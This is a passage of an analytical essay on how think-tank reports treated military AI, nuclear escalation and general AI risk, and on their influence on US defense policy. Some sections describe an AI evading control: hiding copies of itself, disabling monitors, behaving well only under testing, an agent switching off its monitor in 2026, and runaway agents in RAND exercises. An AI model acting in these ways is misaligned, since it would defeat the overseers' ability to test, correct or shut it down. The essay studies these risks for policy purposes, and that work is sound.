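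Better intelligence could also reassure governments. If each side can see that the other is not preparing an attack, neither has to assume the worst, and both may need fewer weapons. But this requires roughly equal access to the technology. If only one side has it, the other will feel exposed, and the same sensors that show no attack is coming could help find its missile launchers. Geist and Lohn added that a government that believed it could predict an opponent's reactions might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

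Geist and Lohn's most unusual idea was for a country to share its crisis-advice software with its enemy. If both sides knew how the software would judge each action, neither would cross a threshold by mistake. However, the enemy might then go right up to the threshold or search for ways to trick the system. Geist and Lohn replied that engineers should design the software to be safe even if an enemy obtained a copy. This is good practice in computer security, but it does not fully address the risk that the enemy would go right up to the threshold. The proposal also assumes that leaders would follow the software's advice even when frightened. If they did not, the enemy could not use that advice to predict their actions.

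Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI doubted that AI alone would cause a nuclear war. They thought political tension, poor communication and unclear signals would be at least as important. This is consistent with the false alarms, none of which led to war. It also means that a government can reduce the danger from AI with measures unrelated to AI, such as lowering the alert status of its weapons so that there is more time to check a false alarm.

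The workshop participants expected the greatest danger just after AI made something new possible, before people understood its limits. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly suggests that AI's effect on stability may change as people gain experience with it. CNAS's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) observed that militaries are increasingly integrating AI into their systems, so the risky period may have begun for some uses.

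How long a military remains unsure of an AI system's abilities will depend on the system's task. A military can test tracking software on its own missile trucks, count how often the software finds them and learn how to hide them better. It can test a warning system against ordinary rocket launches and known causes of false alarms. It has no comparable test for an AI adviser on nuclear war, because a simulated crisis cannot show how real leaders would behave.

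## What the reports said about general AI risk

Most of the AI failures the think tanks described between 2016 and 2021 were mistakes. General AI risk is the separate danger that people may be unable to control highly capable AI, whether or not it is part of a weapon. Writers on the subject usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a person, or superintelligence, which would far surpass people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the danger in *Superintelligence* (2014), two years before the first of the main reports.

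None of the main reports analyzed this danger at length, though four of them touched on it.

| Report | What it contains | Kind of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Scharre, CNAS, 2016 | A footnote on the problems AGI might bring | Mention |
| Geist and Lohn, RAND, 2018 | Superintelligence as one of four futures, with reasons for setting it aside | Reasoned dismissal |
| Lewis, CNA, August 2018 | A judgment that general AI is decades away, if it is possible | Reasoned dismissal |
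| Arnold and Toner, CSET, 2021 | Categories from AI safety research, applied to present-day accidents | Borrowed concept |

### Scharre's footnote

In his 2016 report, Scharre explained that autonomous systems are brittle because they do exactly what they are programmed to do and cannot fall back on common sense when the situation changes. In a footnote, he wrote that AGI could in theory consider the wider context and adapt, but that it would bring "other potentially more serious challenges", and he referred readers to Bostrom.

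Scharre's own method would have been hard to apply to those challenges. He defined a failure as a loss of effective control, meaning that a system no longer behaves as its operator intends. That definition covers a disobedient AGI as well as a faulty drone. But damage potential includes only the harm a system can do before someone corrects it, and Scharre presumed that even a system beyond human reach would stop once its task was complete. An AI that copied itself to other computers and avoided correction might have no such limit.

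Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* has a chapter on the rise of intelligent machines, including AGI. But he did not discuss AGI when he presented the book in the talk transcribed in Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018). He told the audience that autonomy worried him more in cyberspace than on the ground, because programs can interact in milliseconds and the pressure to automate is greater. RAND later set its own scenario of runaway AI in cyberspace.

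### RAND's argument for setting superintelligence aside

Geist and Lohn considered four possible futures. AI might stall, improve in small steps, jump ahead in a "limited breakout", or become superintelligent. Their reason for setting the last one aside drew on Bostrom and went roughly as follows:

1. An AI that can improve itself might become superintelligent within hours or minutes, while making few or no mistakes.
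2. It would then either solve humanity's problems or destroy humanity, on purpose or as a side effect of something else.
3. A benevolent superintelligence would prevent nuclear war. For a malevolent one, nuclear weapons would be just one of many ways to kill everyone.
4. Either way, nuclear security would become a trivial matter.

Geist and Lohn added that most AI experts did not seem to consider superintelligence imminent or inevitable. People who worried about it replied that such extreme stakes deserve attention even if the probability is low. Geist and Lohn reported this reply without saying whether they accepted it.

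The argument shows at most that nuclear strategy would be pointless after a superintelligence appeared, and it doesn't cover the months or years before. A government that thought a rival was close to building one might consider sabotage or an attack while it still had the chance, which would give the rival reason to put its forces on alert. This could happen even if neither country was close. Geist and Lohn's main point about missile tracking was that belief in a capability can be dangerous whether or not the capability works, and the same reasoning applies here.

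The second step also leaves out the possibility of a superintelligence that obeys one government. That government's rivals might see their nuclear weapons as their last protection, which would make nuclear strategy more important.

### Whether "limited breakout" fills the gap

An AI could be dangerous long before it became a superintelligence that surpassed people at everything. Geist and Lohn allowed for AIs short of superintelligence. In a limited breakout, an AI makes a large, sudden jump in ability but remains inferior to people in at least some respects. For example, a program might rewrite itself until it reached the limits of its hardware. They thought two decades of steady progress would lead to AI with broadly similar abilities.

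The reports covered this level of ability but mostly left out the problem of control. They predicted that people would use such an AI for what it did best and do the rest themselves, and that the risks would depend on how the AI was fallible. The dangers they described were errors, misplaced trust and enemy tricks.

A model that is better than any person at breaking into computers but cannot repair a generator belongs in the limited breakout case, because it is inferior to people in one respect. If it pursued a goal its operators did not want, it could still hide copies of itself and disable the programs that monitor it. Making it less fallible would increase this danger, because it would be better at hiding. Geist and Lohn's summary of expert opinion includes resistance to human control only under superintelligence, as the view of the Subversionists.

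Some participants in RAND's workshops discussed controlling AI itself. Several AI researchers suggested that computer hardware might become the main limit on progress and that governments could perhaps control AI through the few factories that make advanced chips. But at the last workshop, most participants doubted that arms control for AI was feasible or desirable. Many thought it would either be impossible or require unacceptable measures, such as interning AI researchers.

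One group there proposed nearly the opposite, that a future AI could run an arms control treaty by monitoring compliance and ruling on violations without human input. Governments would then have to trust the AI's goals as well as its accuracy, an issue the paper had avoided by setting superintelligence aside.

### How CSET came by its three classes of failure

Arnold and Toner divided AI failures into failures of robustness, specification and assurance, a scheme they took from AI safety researchers. They thanked Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team for developing it. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, when describing how fragile existing systems are.

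Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, called that paper a landmark in a field that focuses on long-term risks from AGI. It identified five problems:

- avoiding harmful side effects
- preventing reward hacking
- supervising systems when people cannot check everything they do
- letting systems explore safely
- keeping them reliable in unfamiliar conditions

These problems apply to current as well as future AI, so Arnold and Toner could apply the ideas to ordinary accidents without distorting them. One of their invented scenarios is a clear case of a harmful side effect. During a heat wave, software that runs a company's power plants earns huge profits by rapidly shifting production between them. Nobody had programmed it to account for wear on the equipment, so dozens of turbines fail and cause blackouts.

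In *IAA Report on AI Safety and Assurance*, written for a Johns Hopkins University institute, Wang and Englander traced research on catastrophic risk from very advanced AI to a few internet communities. Engineers who certify machines and researchers who worried about the long-term future were at first only vaguely aware of each other's work, but they later began to hold joint conferences.

Wang and Englander explained that a powerful system is liable to find unexpected and possibly dangerous solutions in any gap between what people want and what they tell it to pursue. A specification failure can therefore become more dangerous as AI improves. This point did not carry over to CSET's brief, in which Arnold and Toner put more weight on the fragility of existing AI. They wrote that future versions might be less prone to accidents, but that this was not guaranteed.

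The warning that an AI might resist control takes up one sentence. The scenario that follows, in which an autopilot counteracts its pilots, illustrates resistance that engineers had built in. The sentence also mentions the stranger possibility that a system might learn to resist during training, which the scenario does not illustrate.

### What CNA's reports said

In August 2018, Lewis dismissed the fear that AI would destroy humanity, mainly because he thought general AI was at least decades away. He advised diplomats to discuss general AI separately from existing weapons, which is sensible because a treaty on armed drones would do little about an AI in a company's data center.

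His forecast is harder to defend. Less than seven years later, a RAND expert told a Senate subcommittee that AGI could plausibly emerge and that the government should plan for it. Even a correct forecast of "decades" would not have justified putting off the subject, because the Navy keeps ships for decades.

Lewis's 2019 plan for the Navy dealt entirely with making particular uses of AI safe. Stumborg and colleagues' 2021 method also favored familiar problems, because they left out any concern that nobody could measure, test or act on. This filter makes a checklist usable, but it tends to exclude dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure.

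### The case for a narrow focus, and the objection to it

The researchers gave some reasons for their choices. Scharre had no track record to study even for fully autonomous weapons, let alone AGI. Geist and Lohn saw little agreement on how AI would develop. Arnold and Toner chose scenarios with technology that already existed or soon would. They noted that federal agencies still use COBOL, a programming language from 1960, and that the fragile models of 2020 might also be in use decades later.

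There was little evidence of AI working against people. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found only eight with some degree of malicious intent. The AI itself could count as the malicious party in just two of these. In one, computer-controlled opponents in a video game exploited a bug to overpower human players, and in the other, Wikipedia bots kept undoing each other's edits.

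Authors may also have been cautious because they wanted to stay credible with officials. Geist and Lohn wrote that their experts dismissed "the Hollywood nightmare" of AIs attacking humanity with nuclear weapons, and Scharre wrote that science fiction fed fears of runaway robots. But none of them gave credibility as a reason for a narrow focus, so this is a guess. Lack of interest from funders probably does not explain CSET's focus, since its main funder was already worried about advanced AI.

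The main objection to the reports is that they recommended safeguards without addressing whether an AI might try to defeat them. For example, if a targeting program makes a mistake in 1 percent of cases, 1,000 realistic tests will reveal about ten mistakes. But if an AI can tell a test from real use and misbehaves only in real use, even a million tests will not reveal the misbehavior. Monitoring has the same weakness if the AI can switch off the monitor, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

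Scharre's physical limits, such as giving a drone fewer missiles, avoid this failure because they work whatever the reason for the drone's misbehavior. The narrow focus was reasonable for any one of these reports, especially those about weapons that could not write their own code. It is harder to justify for the four institutes together, because all of them left loss of control for others to address.

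Other researchers with government ties did address the question of control. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) came from the National Intelligence University, which educates American intelligence officers.

### RAND returns to the subject

In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of risks that could set back or end human civilization. RAND did the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security, and Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) published the results. Edward Geist, one of those colleagues, had also co-written a 2018 report that set superintelligence aside.

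RAND then made AGI a subject in its own right. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told the Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity that AGI could cause trouble in five ways:

- It could suddenly give one country a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate in kind.
- It could shift power more broadly toward the countries that make the best use of it.
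- It could teach nonexperts to build dangerous weapons.
- It could become an independent actor, beyond human control, that resists being turned off.
- The race to build it could lead to war, even if governments were wrong about how close it was.

The earlier reports had left out the fourth problem. The fifth concerns the period before anyone has AGI, which was missing from the 2018 argument. Mitre did not estimate how likely any of the five was, and his testimony is more a list of things to plan for than evidence that they will happen.

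*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, examined general AI risk in relations between states, including the nuclear balance. Mitre edited the collection with Michael Horowitz, who had worked with Scharre on autonomous weapons at CNAS ten years earlier.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they examined three methods.

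| Method | Finding |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not enough, even with all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads |
| Engineered diseases | Plausible, if the AI could also reach people who isolated themselves |
| Heating the climate | Plausible with a few hundred million tons of very powerful greenhouse gases, though not with carbon dioxide |

The second finding rests on arithmetic. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of about eight billion people would leave some 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could be enough for humanity to recover. To leave only 4,000 survivors, the disease would have to kill 99.99995 percent. The AI would therefore need some way to find people in hiding.

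Vermeer's team judged that the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter from nuclear strikes would be cataclysmic but would leave survivors. This contradicts part of RAND's 2018 paper, in which Geist and Lohn called nuclear strikes a possible method of extinction.

According to Vermeer, an AI would have to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt it as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep running after society collapsed. He concluded that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He thought someone might unintentionally create an AI with all four abilities, but its attack would still be deliberate.

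Vermeer opposed shutting down AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. He favored safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics.

The study considers only extinction, which is a very high bar. One objection, raised in an online discussion that Existential Risk Observatory started in reply, was that an AI already in control could order some people to kill others and take as long as it liked. This weakens the argument that humans would survive by adapting, which works best against a single attack. An AI could also take power permanently and leave most people alive, a catastrophe that the study would not count.

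### Exercises with runaway agents and a race to AGI

RAND also ran exercises on what officials might do if they lost control of AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, each with different participants. The format allowed 10 to 16 people, who spent two hours playing the president's senior security advisers. They first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's computer networks, with no known motive.

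The participants wanted very different and incompatible responses to an attack depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. This links general AI risk to inadvertent escalation. If US officials mistook a runaway AI for a Chinese operation, they might retaliate against China, whose leaders would know only that the United States had attacked them.

Many participants doubted that the government could respond effectively once the agents had spread so far. They wanted experts who could analyze an AI quickly, backup systems for power, water and communications, and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines. The designers assumed the attack had already happened, so the exercise is not evidence of how likely one is. RAND funded the work from its own income and from donors that included Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder. It stated that donors had no influence on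 the findings.

A second scenario, Two Moonshots, was about rivalry. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) described six runs in which American intelligence learned that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked the government for support.

Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or slow China's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. So how seriously officials take general AI risk could affect the race that Scharre feared would lead militaries to neglect safety. The exercises cannot show which group was right, but they do show that advisers on military competition can no longer easily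 treat general AI risk as a minor issue.

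## How far the reports reached defense officials and policy

The players in RAND's exercises only pretended to advise a president. It is harder to tell whether real officials used the earlier think-tank reports, because governments seldom explain where an idea came from. Several kinds of evidence bear on the question, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

- Officials attended a workshop or heard a briefing.
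- A government agency paid for the work.
- An author held a relevant office.
- An official document cites the report.
- A policy follows one of its proposals.
- An official credits the report with a decision.

A proposal may closely match a policy without having influenced it, because both came from a common source or because the proposal described something the department was already doing. In the table, "related work" means the evidence concerns something else by the same author.

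| Report | Officials heard it | Agency paid | Author held office | Official document cites it | Policy resembles a proposal | Official credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre, 2016 | Related work | No | Yes, earlier | Related work | Partly | None known |
| Geist and Lohn, 2018 | Yes, at a workshop | No | Yes, later | Yes | No clear case | None known |
| Lewis, August 2018 | Author interviewed | Yes | Yes, earlier | Related work | No clear case | None known |
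| Lewis, 2019 | Author interviewed | Probably | Yes, earlier | None known | Weakly | None known |
| Arnold and Toner, 2021 | Not known | No | Not known | None known | Weakly, in civilian policy | None known |
| Stumborg and colleagues, 2021 | Navy sponsor | Yes | Not known | None known | Partly | None known |

Because the last column is empty, any claim that the reports had influence has to rest on weaker evidence. They may still have had some, since officials gain little by crediting a think tank in public.

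### Workshops, briefings and contracts

The clearest case of direct contact with officials is RAND's third workshop, in June 2017, where Geist and Lohn asked staff from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department's arms control bureau how they would handle the problems raised in the first two workshops. The paper came out in 2018, so these officials were partly its sources, and it may reflect their views as much as it changed them.

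The arms control bureau later sponsored the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), which studied AI in nuclear command and control and proposed confidence-building measures. The workshop may have encouraged this, but the major advances in AI over the intervening six years would have been reason enough to sponsor the study.

On 24 October 2018, Scharre gave his best-documented briefing, to Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA), a Pentagon program that gathers outside research for military commands. NSI's *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War* (2018) lists the talk as part of the "SMA DHS Speaker Series", where DHS presumably stands for the Department of Homeland Security. It does not list the audience, and nothing shows that a senior decision-maker heard the talk.

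Scharre's slides covered the Patriot shootdowns, stock market flash crashes, failures that repeat across many systems, and the danger of unintended escalation. He also quoted Pentagon leaders at length. In August 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had warned of robots "that we don't know how to control", a problem he thought was far in the future but needed attention at once. That same month Frank Kendall, the head of acquisition, had feared a "fundamental disadvantage" if other countries accepted fewer limits than the United States.

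Senior officials were already debating the subject in public two years before the talk. Both remarks came after Scharre's 2016 report, but the slides don't connect them to it. According to NSI's *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War* (2022), SMA hosted Scharre again in June 2022, which suggests that the organizers found his work useful.

CNA's contracts are stronger evidence of demand. The Office of Naval Research sponsored the report by Stumborg and colleagues, so someone in the Navy wanted the question answered, and the sponsors approved the report's public release. But the report represents CNA's opinion, not necessarily the sponsor's, and sponsoring it did not commit the Navy to following its advice.

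Press coverage is weaker evidence than any of this, because officials are only some of the people who read it. *The New York Times* covered Scharre's 2016 report within weeks, and CSET announced that *National Defense* magazine had interviewed Toner about the accidents brief.

### Careers that ran in both directions

Scharre worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013, according to a New York Times speaker biography. He led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ask Me Anything featuring Paul Scharre*. Markoff (2016) introduced the CNAS report in *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons* as the work of a former Pentagon official who had helped set the policy.

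The 2012 directive was already meant to reduce both the likelihood and the consequences of failures, and Scharre's idea of damage potential develops the second aim. Because the directive came before the report, any influence behind their similarities ran from the government to the think tank. Scharre had also worked at the department, so he could write with authority about how defense officials think.

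CNAS (2021) listed Michael Horowitz as an adjunct senior fellow in March 2021. In 2022 he joined the Pentagon to direct its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which handled the revision of Directive 3000.09. He had already written with Scharre about the definition of autonomous weapons and about nuclear stability. His appointment is probably the most direct route by which the think tanks' ideas could have entered a policy. But a directive also has to satisfy lawyers, the armed services and the deputy secretary, so one official cannot insert his own views unchecked.

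Several other people held posts on both sides:

- Robert Work led CNAS before he became deputy secretary of defense in 2014, and later returned as a senior fellow.
- Jason Matheny left CSET for the Biden White House and became RAND's president in 2022.
- Andrew Lohn, the co-author of RAND's 2018 paper, moved to CSET and later served on the National Security Council staff.
- Larry Lewis advised the State Department on protecting civilians before he wrote CNA's reports on AI.
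- Colin Kahl was under secretary of defense for policy from 2021 to 2023. He then co-wrote a 2025 CNAS report on AI and nuclear weapons, which Horowitz (2026) cites.

These careers show that the authors had access to officials, or were officials themselves, but not that anyone changed a decision. They also make it easy to count the same influence twice. Work, for example, was the deputy secretary whose warning about faster enemy machines appears in Scharre's slides. One advisory board later interviewed him as a CNAS fellow, and he was vice chairman of a separate commission. If all these bodies reached similar conclusions, it may be partly because they kept hearing from the same people.

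Similar concerns also developed inside the military, not necessarily because of think-tank reports. Hall, writing from the Joint Staff in 2017, thought the record of existing defensive weapons showed a need for safeguards against friendly fire and unintentional escalation. He did not cite Scharre's report in his notes, though it had come out 16 months earlier. In 2018 a National Defense University school gave an award to a story by Price and colleagues about an AI-assisted nuclear exchange.

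### The Defense Innovation Board's principles

In July 2018 the Defense Department asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, to propose ethical principles for its use of AI. The board published its *AI Principles* in October 2019. The supporting document contains the clearest official use of the think tanks' work on accidents.

The Defense Innovation Board warned that time pressure could lead to the deployment of poorly understood systems. It said the results might include accidents or unintended engagements, such as a "flash war," that destabilize relations between countries. A footnote in the board's document cites Geist and Lohn's paper, Danzig's *Technology Roulette*, a CNAS project on AI and international stability, and a SIPRI volume.

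The footnote cites these works at the relevant point, but carelessly. It misprints the RAND paper's year and changes "nuclear war" in the paper's title to "international war". It lists all four works as reading on nuclear risks and cites nothing by Scharre, who had used the term "flash war" in print a year earlier. The board evidently knew of the four works, but the footnote does not show how closely the board's staff had read them.

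The board also met several of the authors. Danzig attended an expert session, and the board interviewed Lewis, Horowitz, Work, Matheny and CSET's Michael Page. CNA belonged to an internal working group of about 25 organizations. But the board heard from more than 100 experts in all, including a representative of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and noted that the people it named did not necessarily endorse the result.

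One of the board's five proposed principles was that AI systems should be "governable". Systems should be able to detect and avoid unintended harm, and people or automatic mechanisms should be able to switch off any that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". When the department adopted the principles in February 2020, it kept the ability to switch systems off but dropped the word "escalatory", referring only to "unintended behavior".

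Omitting escalation from the adopted version may matter little, since "unintended behavior" already covers unintended escalation, and the shorter wording is easier to apply to systems such as payroll programs. But the board's version would have reminded engineers to test how a weapon reacts to an enemy's weapon.

The principle may also have come from sources that don't depend on the think-tank reports. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, the association had urged the board to require automatic deactivation of autonomous systems that lose contact with their operators. The board cited research on how to interrupt a learning system without teaching it to resist or avoid interruption.

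The board went further on general AI risk than most of those reports had. In a footnote to the same principle, it wrote that concerns about AI systems learning to disobey commands "are not unreasonable", and gave this as a reason for the principle's wording. It did not insist that people be able to disable every AI system completely, because the department already had weapons that nobody could recall after a certain point and a stricter rule for AI might constrain it.

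This concern probably came from AI researchers. The supporting document cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the board had consulted its lead author, Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI. The document also cites the DeepMind post on which CSET based its three classes of failure, and it did so two years before CSET's brief. A Pentagon document that uses those terms may therefore not have taken them from CSET.

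It is also unclear whether Lewis's plan for the Navy influenced the board. In September 2019 he recommended deliberately managing the risks of each AI application. A month later the board recommended that the department classify its uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk, with more scrutiny for immature or dangerous ones. Lewis might have suggested this in his interview, but the board cited a 2014 National Academy of Sciences study that had already recommended a framework for assessing such risks.

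### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Its final report of March 2021 includes a chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, that covers many of the same dangers as the think-tank reports. The chapter's notes show how the commission used those reports.

| Work cited | What the commission used it for |
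|---|---|
| Scharre's *Army of None* | The long history of autonomous functions in American weapons, and human responsibility for moral judgments |
| Lewis's *Redefining Human Control* | The finding that misidentification caused about half of civilian casualty incidents in Afghanistan |
| Horowitz and Scharre's January 2021 CNAS report | A proposed agreement on incidents between autonomous systems |

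Lewis's main conclusion from the figure was that safeguards were needed throughout the process of using force. The commission did not adopt that conclusion. It cited the figure to argue that AI could make targeting more accurate, which it considered perhaps the main way AI could make war more humane. Lewis also saw this potential, but he had warned against concentrating on the weapon.

The commission clearly adopted a proposal from CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), in which Horowitz and Scharre proposed an autonomous incidents agreement. It recommended that the United States, Russia and China work toward one and cited the report. CNAS held a discussion of the commission's chapter with Horowitz, Scharre and CSET's Toner the week it appeared (CNAS 2021).

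The commission could only advise, however, and the three countries did not make such an agreement. Nor did they adopt its idea of "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop weapons from escalating in certain situations without human intervention. The idea resembles the circuit breakers in Scharre's comparison with stock markets, though the chapter cites nobody for it.

Congress instructed the commission to study the "escalation dynamics" of military AI, according to The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm*, so the commission would probably have discussed escalation even if the think tanks had never written about it. The think tanks may have influenced those instructions, but nothing in the chapter shows this.

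RAND and CSET do not appear in the chapter's notes, although Matheny, CSET's founding director, was one of the commissioners. Notes are an incomplete record of influence, because a commissioner who knows an argument well can make it in a meeting without citing anything.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence disagreed with the think-tank authors, or was more optimistic, on some central questions. It judged in a chapter summary that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and reliable autonomous weapons, whereas Scharre had argued that accidents were inevitable even with careful testing. The commission also thought it unrealistic and undesirable for a person to authorize every step of an attack, because commanders might then turn to less precise unguided weapons.

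The commission accepted that the right amount of human control depends on the situation. A weapon that operates for a long time in a changing city may need more frequent approval than one underwater, where conditions are more predictable and fewer people are at risk. This is close to Scharre's reasoning about hazard and time, though the commission did not propose limits on ammunition or on the number of weapons with the same software.

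The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasted this position with the views of human rights and arms control groups. The commission was closer to Scharre and Lewis on a ban, but it was also defending the government's existing position.

### Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons

The commission's most specific nuclear recommendation was for the United States to state publicly that only people may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It wanted this statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic account of its nuclear policy. It also wanted Russia and China to make similar commitments.

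The next review came out on 27 October 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). In its own *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the document the commission had named for such a pledge, the Department of Defense promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

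The pledge's wording goes further than the commission's. A rule covering only who authorizes a launch would let software produce the warning the president acts on, with nobody checking it. The pledge also includes a human role in actions critical to "informing" the decision, which covers at least part of that danger, one of Geist and Lohn's main concerns. It does not exclude AI from warning systems, and the commission wanted AI to help confirm or reject alarms.

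The think tanks were involved, since Horowitz and Scharre had also proposed strict human control over nuclear launch decisions in their January 2021 report. But the policy was much older. The National Security Council gave the president the decision to use atomic weapons in 1948, as the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* explains, and the commission described its own proposal as a way to affirm existing policy. In 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI center, named nuclear command and control as the one area where he would hesitate to use AI. Britain, France and the United States had jointly made almost the same pledge a few months before the review.

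Such a match is weak evidence of influence if the wording was likely to appear anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the think tanks influenced a document. If a pledge of human control had a 95 percent chance of appearing with their influence and an 85 percent chance without it, finding the pledge raises the reader's estimate only to 53 percent. The term "flash war" is more distinctive. If it had a 60 percent chance of appearing with their influence and a 10 percent chance without it, finding the term raises the estimate from 50 to 86 percent. This is why the board's unusual phrase is better evidence of influence than the government's more important pledge.

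Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was China's first comparable statement with the United States. The commission had reported in 2021 that Chinese participants in unofficial talks were hesitant to promise this, so the statement was progress toward one of the commission's goals.

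The statement is still a sentence in a meeting summary, with no means of verification, and Russia did not join it. It covers the decision to use the weapons but not the warnings and advice that lead up to it, so a president who personally gives the order after a false report from an AI system would not violate it.

The annual defense law of December 2024 made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The policy statement contains no penalty. A stricter bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act of 2023, would have denied federal funds for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. It did not pass in the Congress in which it was introduced.

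None of these pledges includes a ban on uncrewed nuclear launch platforms, a related proposal in the same CNAS report. The most obvious example of such a platform is Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone. A promise that a person will decide on the first use of such a weapon does not settle what happens if the weapon loses contact after launch.

### The 2023 directive and the Political Declaration

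Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed the revised Directive 3000.09 on 25 January 2023, while Horowitz was at the Pentagon. Three weeks later the United States presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary commitments for governments that more than 50 countries eventually endorsed. Some provisions in these two documents resemble the think tanks' recommendations, but each of those provisions could plausibly have come from another source.

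| Provision | Similar think-tank proposal | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The directive requires weapons to keep attacks within the time and area that commanders intend. | Scharre counted range and endurance as sources of risk, and Stumborg and colleagues listed "mission duration and geographic extent". | The 2012 directive already covered time. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed limits on time and area in May 2021. |
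| The directive applies the department's ethical principles to weapons that use AI. | Stumborg and colleagues wanted to turn the principles into engineering requirements. | The department had adopted the principles in 2020 and was applying them across its programs. |
| The declaration commits governments to training that reduces automation bias. | Scharre wanted operators to learn to exercise judgment instead of trusting the machine. | Psychologists had studied automation bias for decades, and the Army had its own research on the Patriot. |
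| The declaration calls for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. | Stumborg and colleagues included this under command and control. | The wording follows the department's 2020 principle. |

In the last row, policy influenced the think tank. Stumborg and colleagues wrote in December 2021 that commanders should be able to "deactivate systems that may engage in unintended behaviors". This closely follows the principle that the department had adopted nearly two years earlier, as would be expected, because they were writing to help the department apply its own policy.

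The addition of "area" to the directive is more interesting. A weapon that must stop or request instructions at a boundary has less "damage potential", in Scharre's term. The directive neither uses that term nor cites his report, so the source of the idea is unclear.

The revision left out his stronger recommendations. It does not require a person to approve each attack, and it keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also sets no limit on how many weapons may run the same software at once or how much ammunition each may carry. Senior reviewers could impose such limits on a particular weapon, but they are not required to, and much of their reasoning is secret.

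The revised directive also omits two of Stumborg and colleagues' main proposals: a mandatory performance requirement for ethical use, and an official joint list of their 565 questions, made as public as possible. It created a working group to advise on reviews, which is easier for a bureaucracy to accept than a public list that outsiders could use to check each weapon.

The February 2023 version of the Political Declaration included a commitment to human control over actions critical to decisions about nuclear weapons, but the version that the United States opened for endorsement that November did not. Dropping the commitment may have made the declaration easier for countries without nuclear weapons to support, but it also separated the promise about nuclear weapons from those about testing and training.

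The policy closest to CSET's recommendations was civilian. Arnold and Toner wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop AI standards. Congress had already ordered the institute to write a framework for managing AI risks, in a law that took effect in January 2021, six months before the brief appeared. The institute published the framework in January 2023. Arnold and Toner's proposal for a national system to collect reports of AI accidents was more distinctive, and the Pentagon's directive contains nothing like it for military AI.

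### Pentagon policy in 2025 and 2026

Under the policies of 2020 to 2024, safety was mostly a condition for using AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the emphasis in an AI strategy of January 2026. He called for an "AI-first" force, told the department to remove obstacles to rapid deployment, and judged that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, in which an AI's aims do not fully match its users' aims.

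This is almost the opposite of Scharre's advice not to let belief in a race rush unsafe systems into use. The strategy is strong evidence that his warning about racing did not become settled policy, though it does not show that the department has stopped testing its weapons. If Chinese or Russian officials read the strategy as proof that the United States is rushing, they have the reason to rush that he feared. However, a military that deploys useful AI too late could also lose lives.

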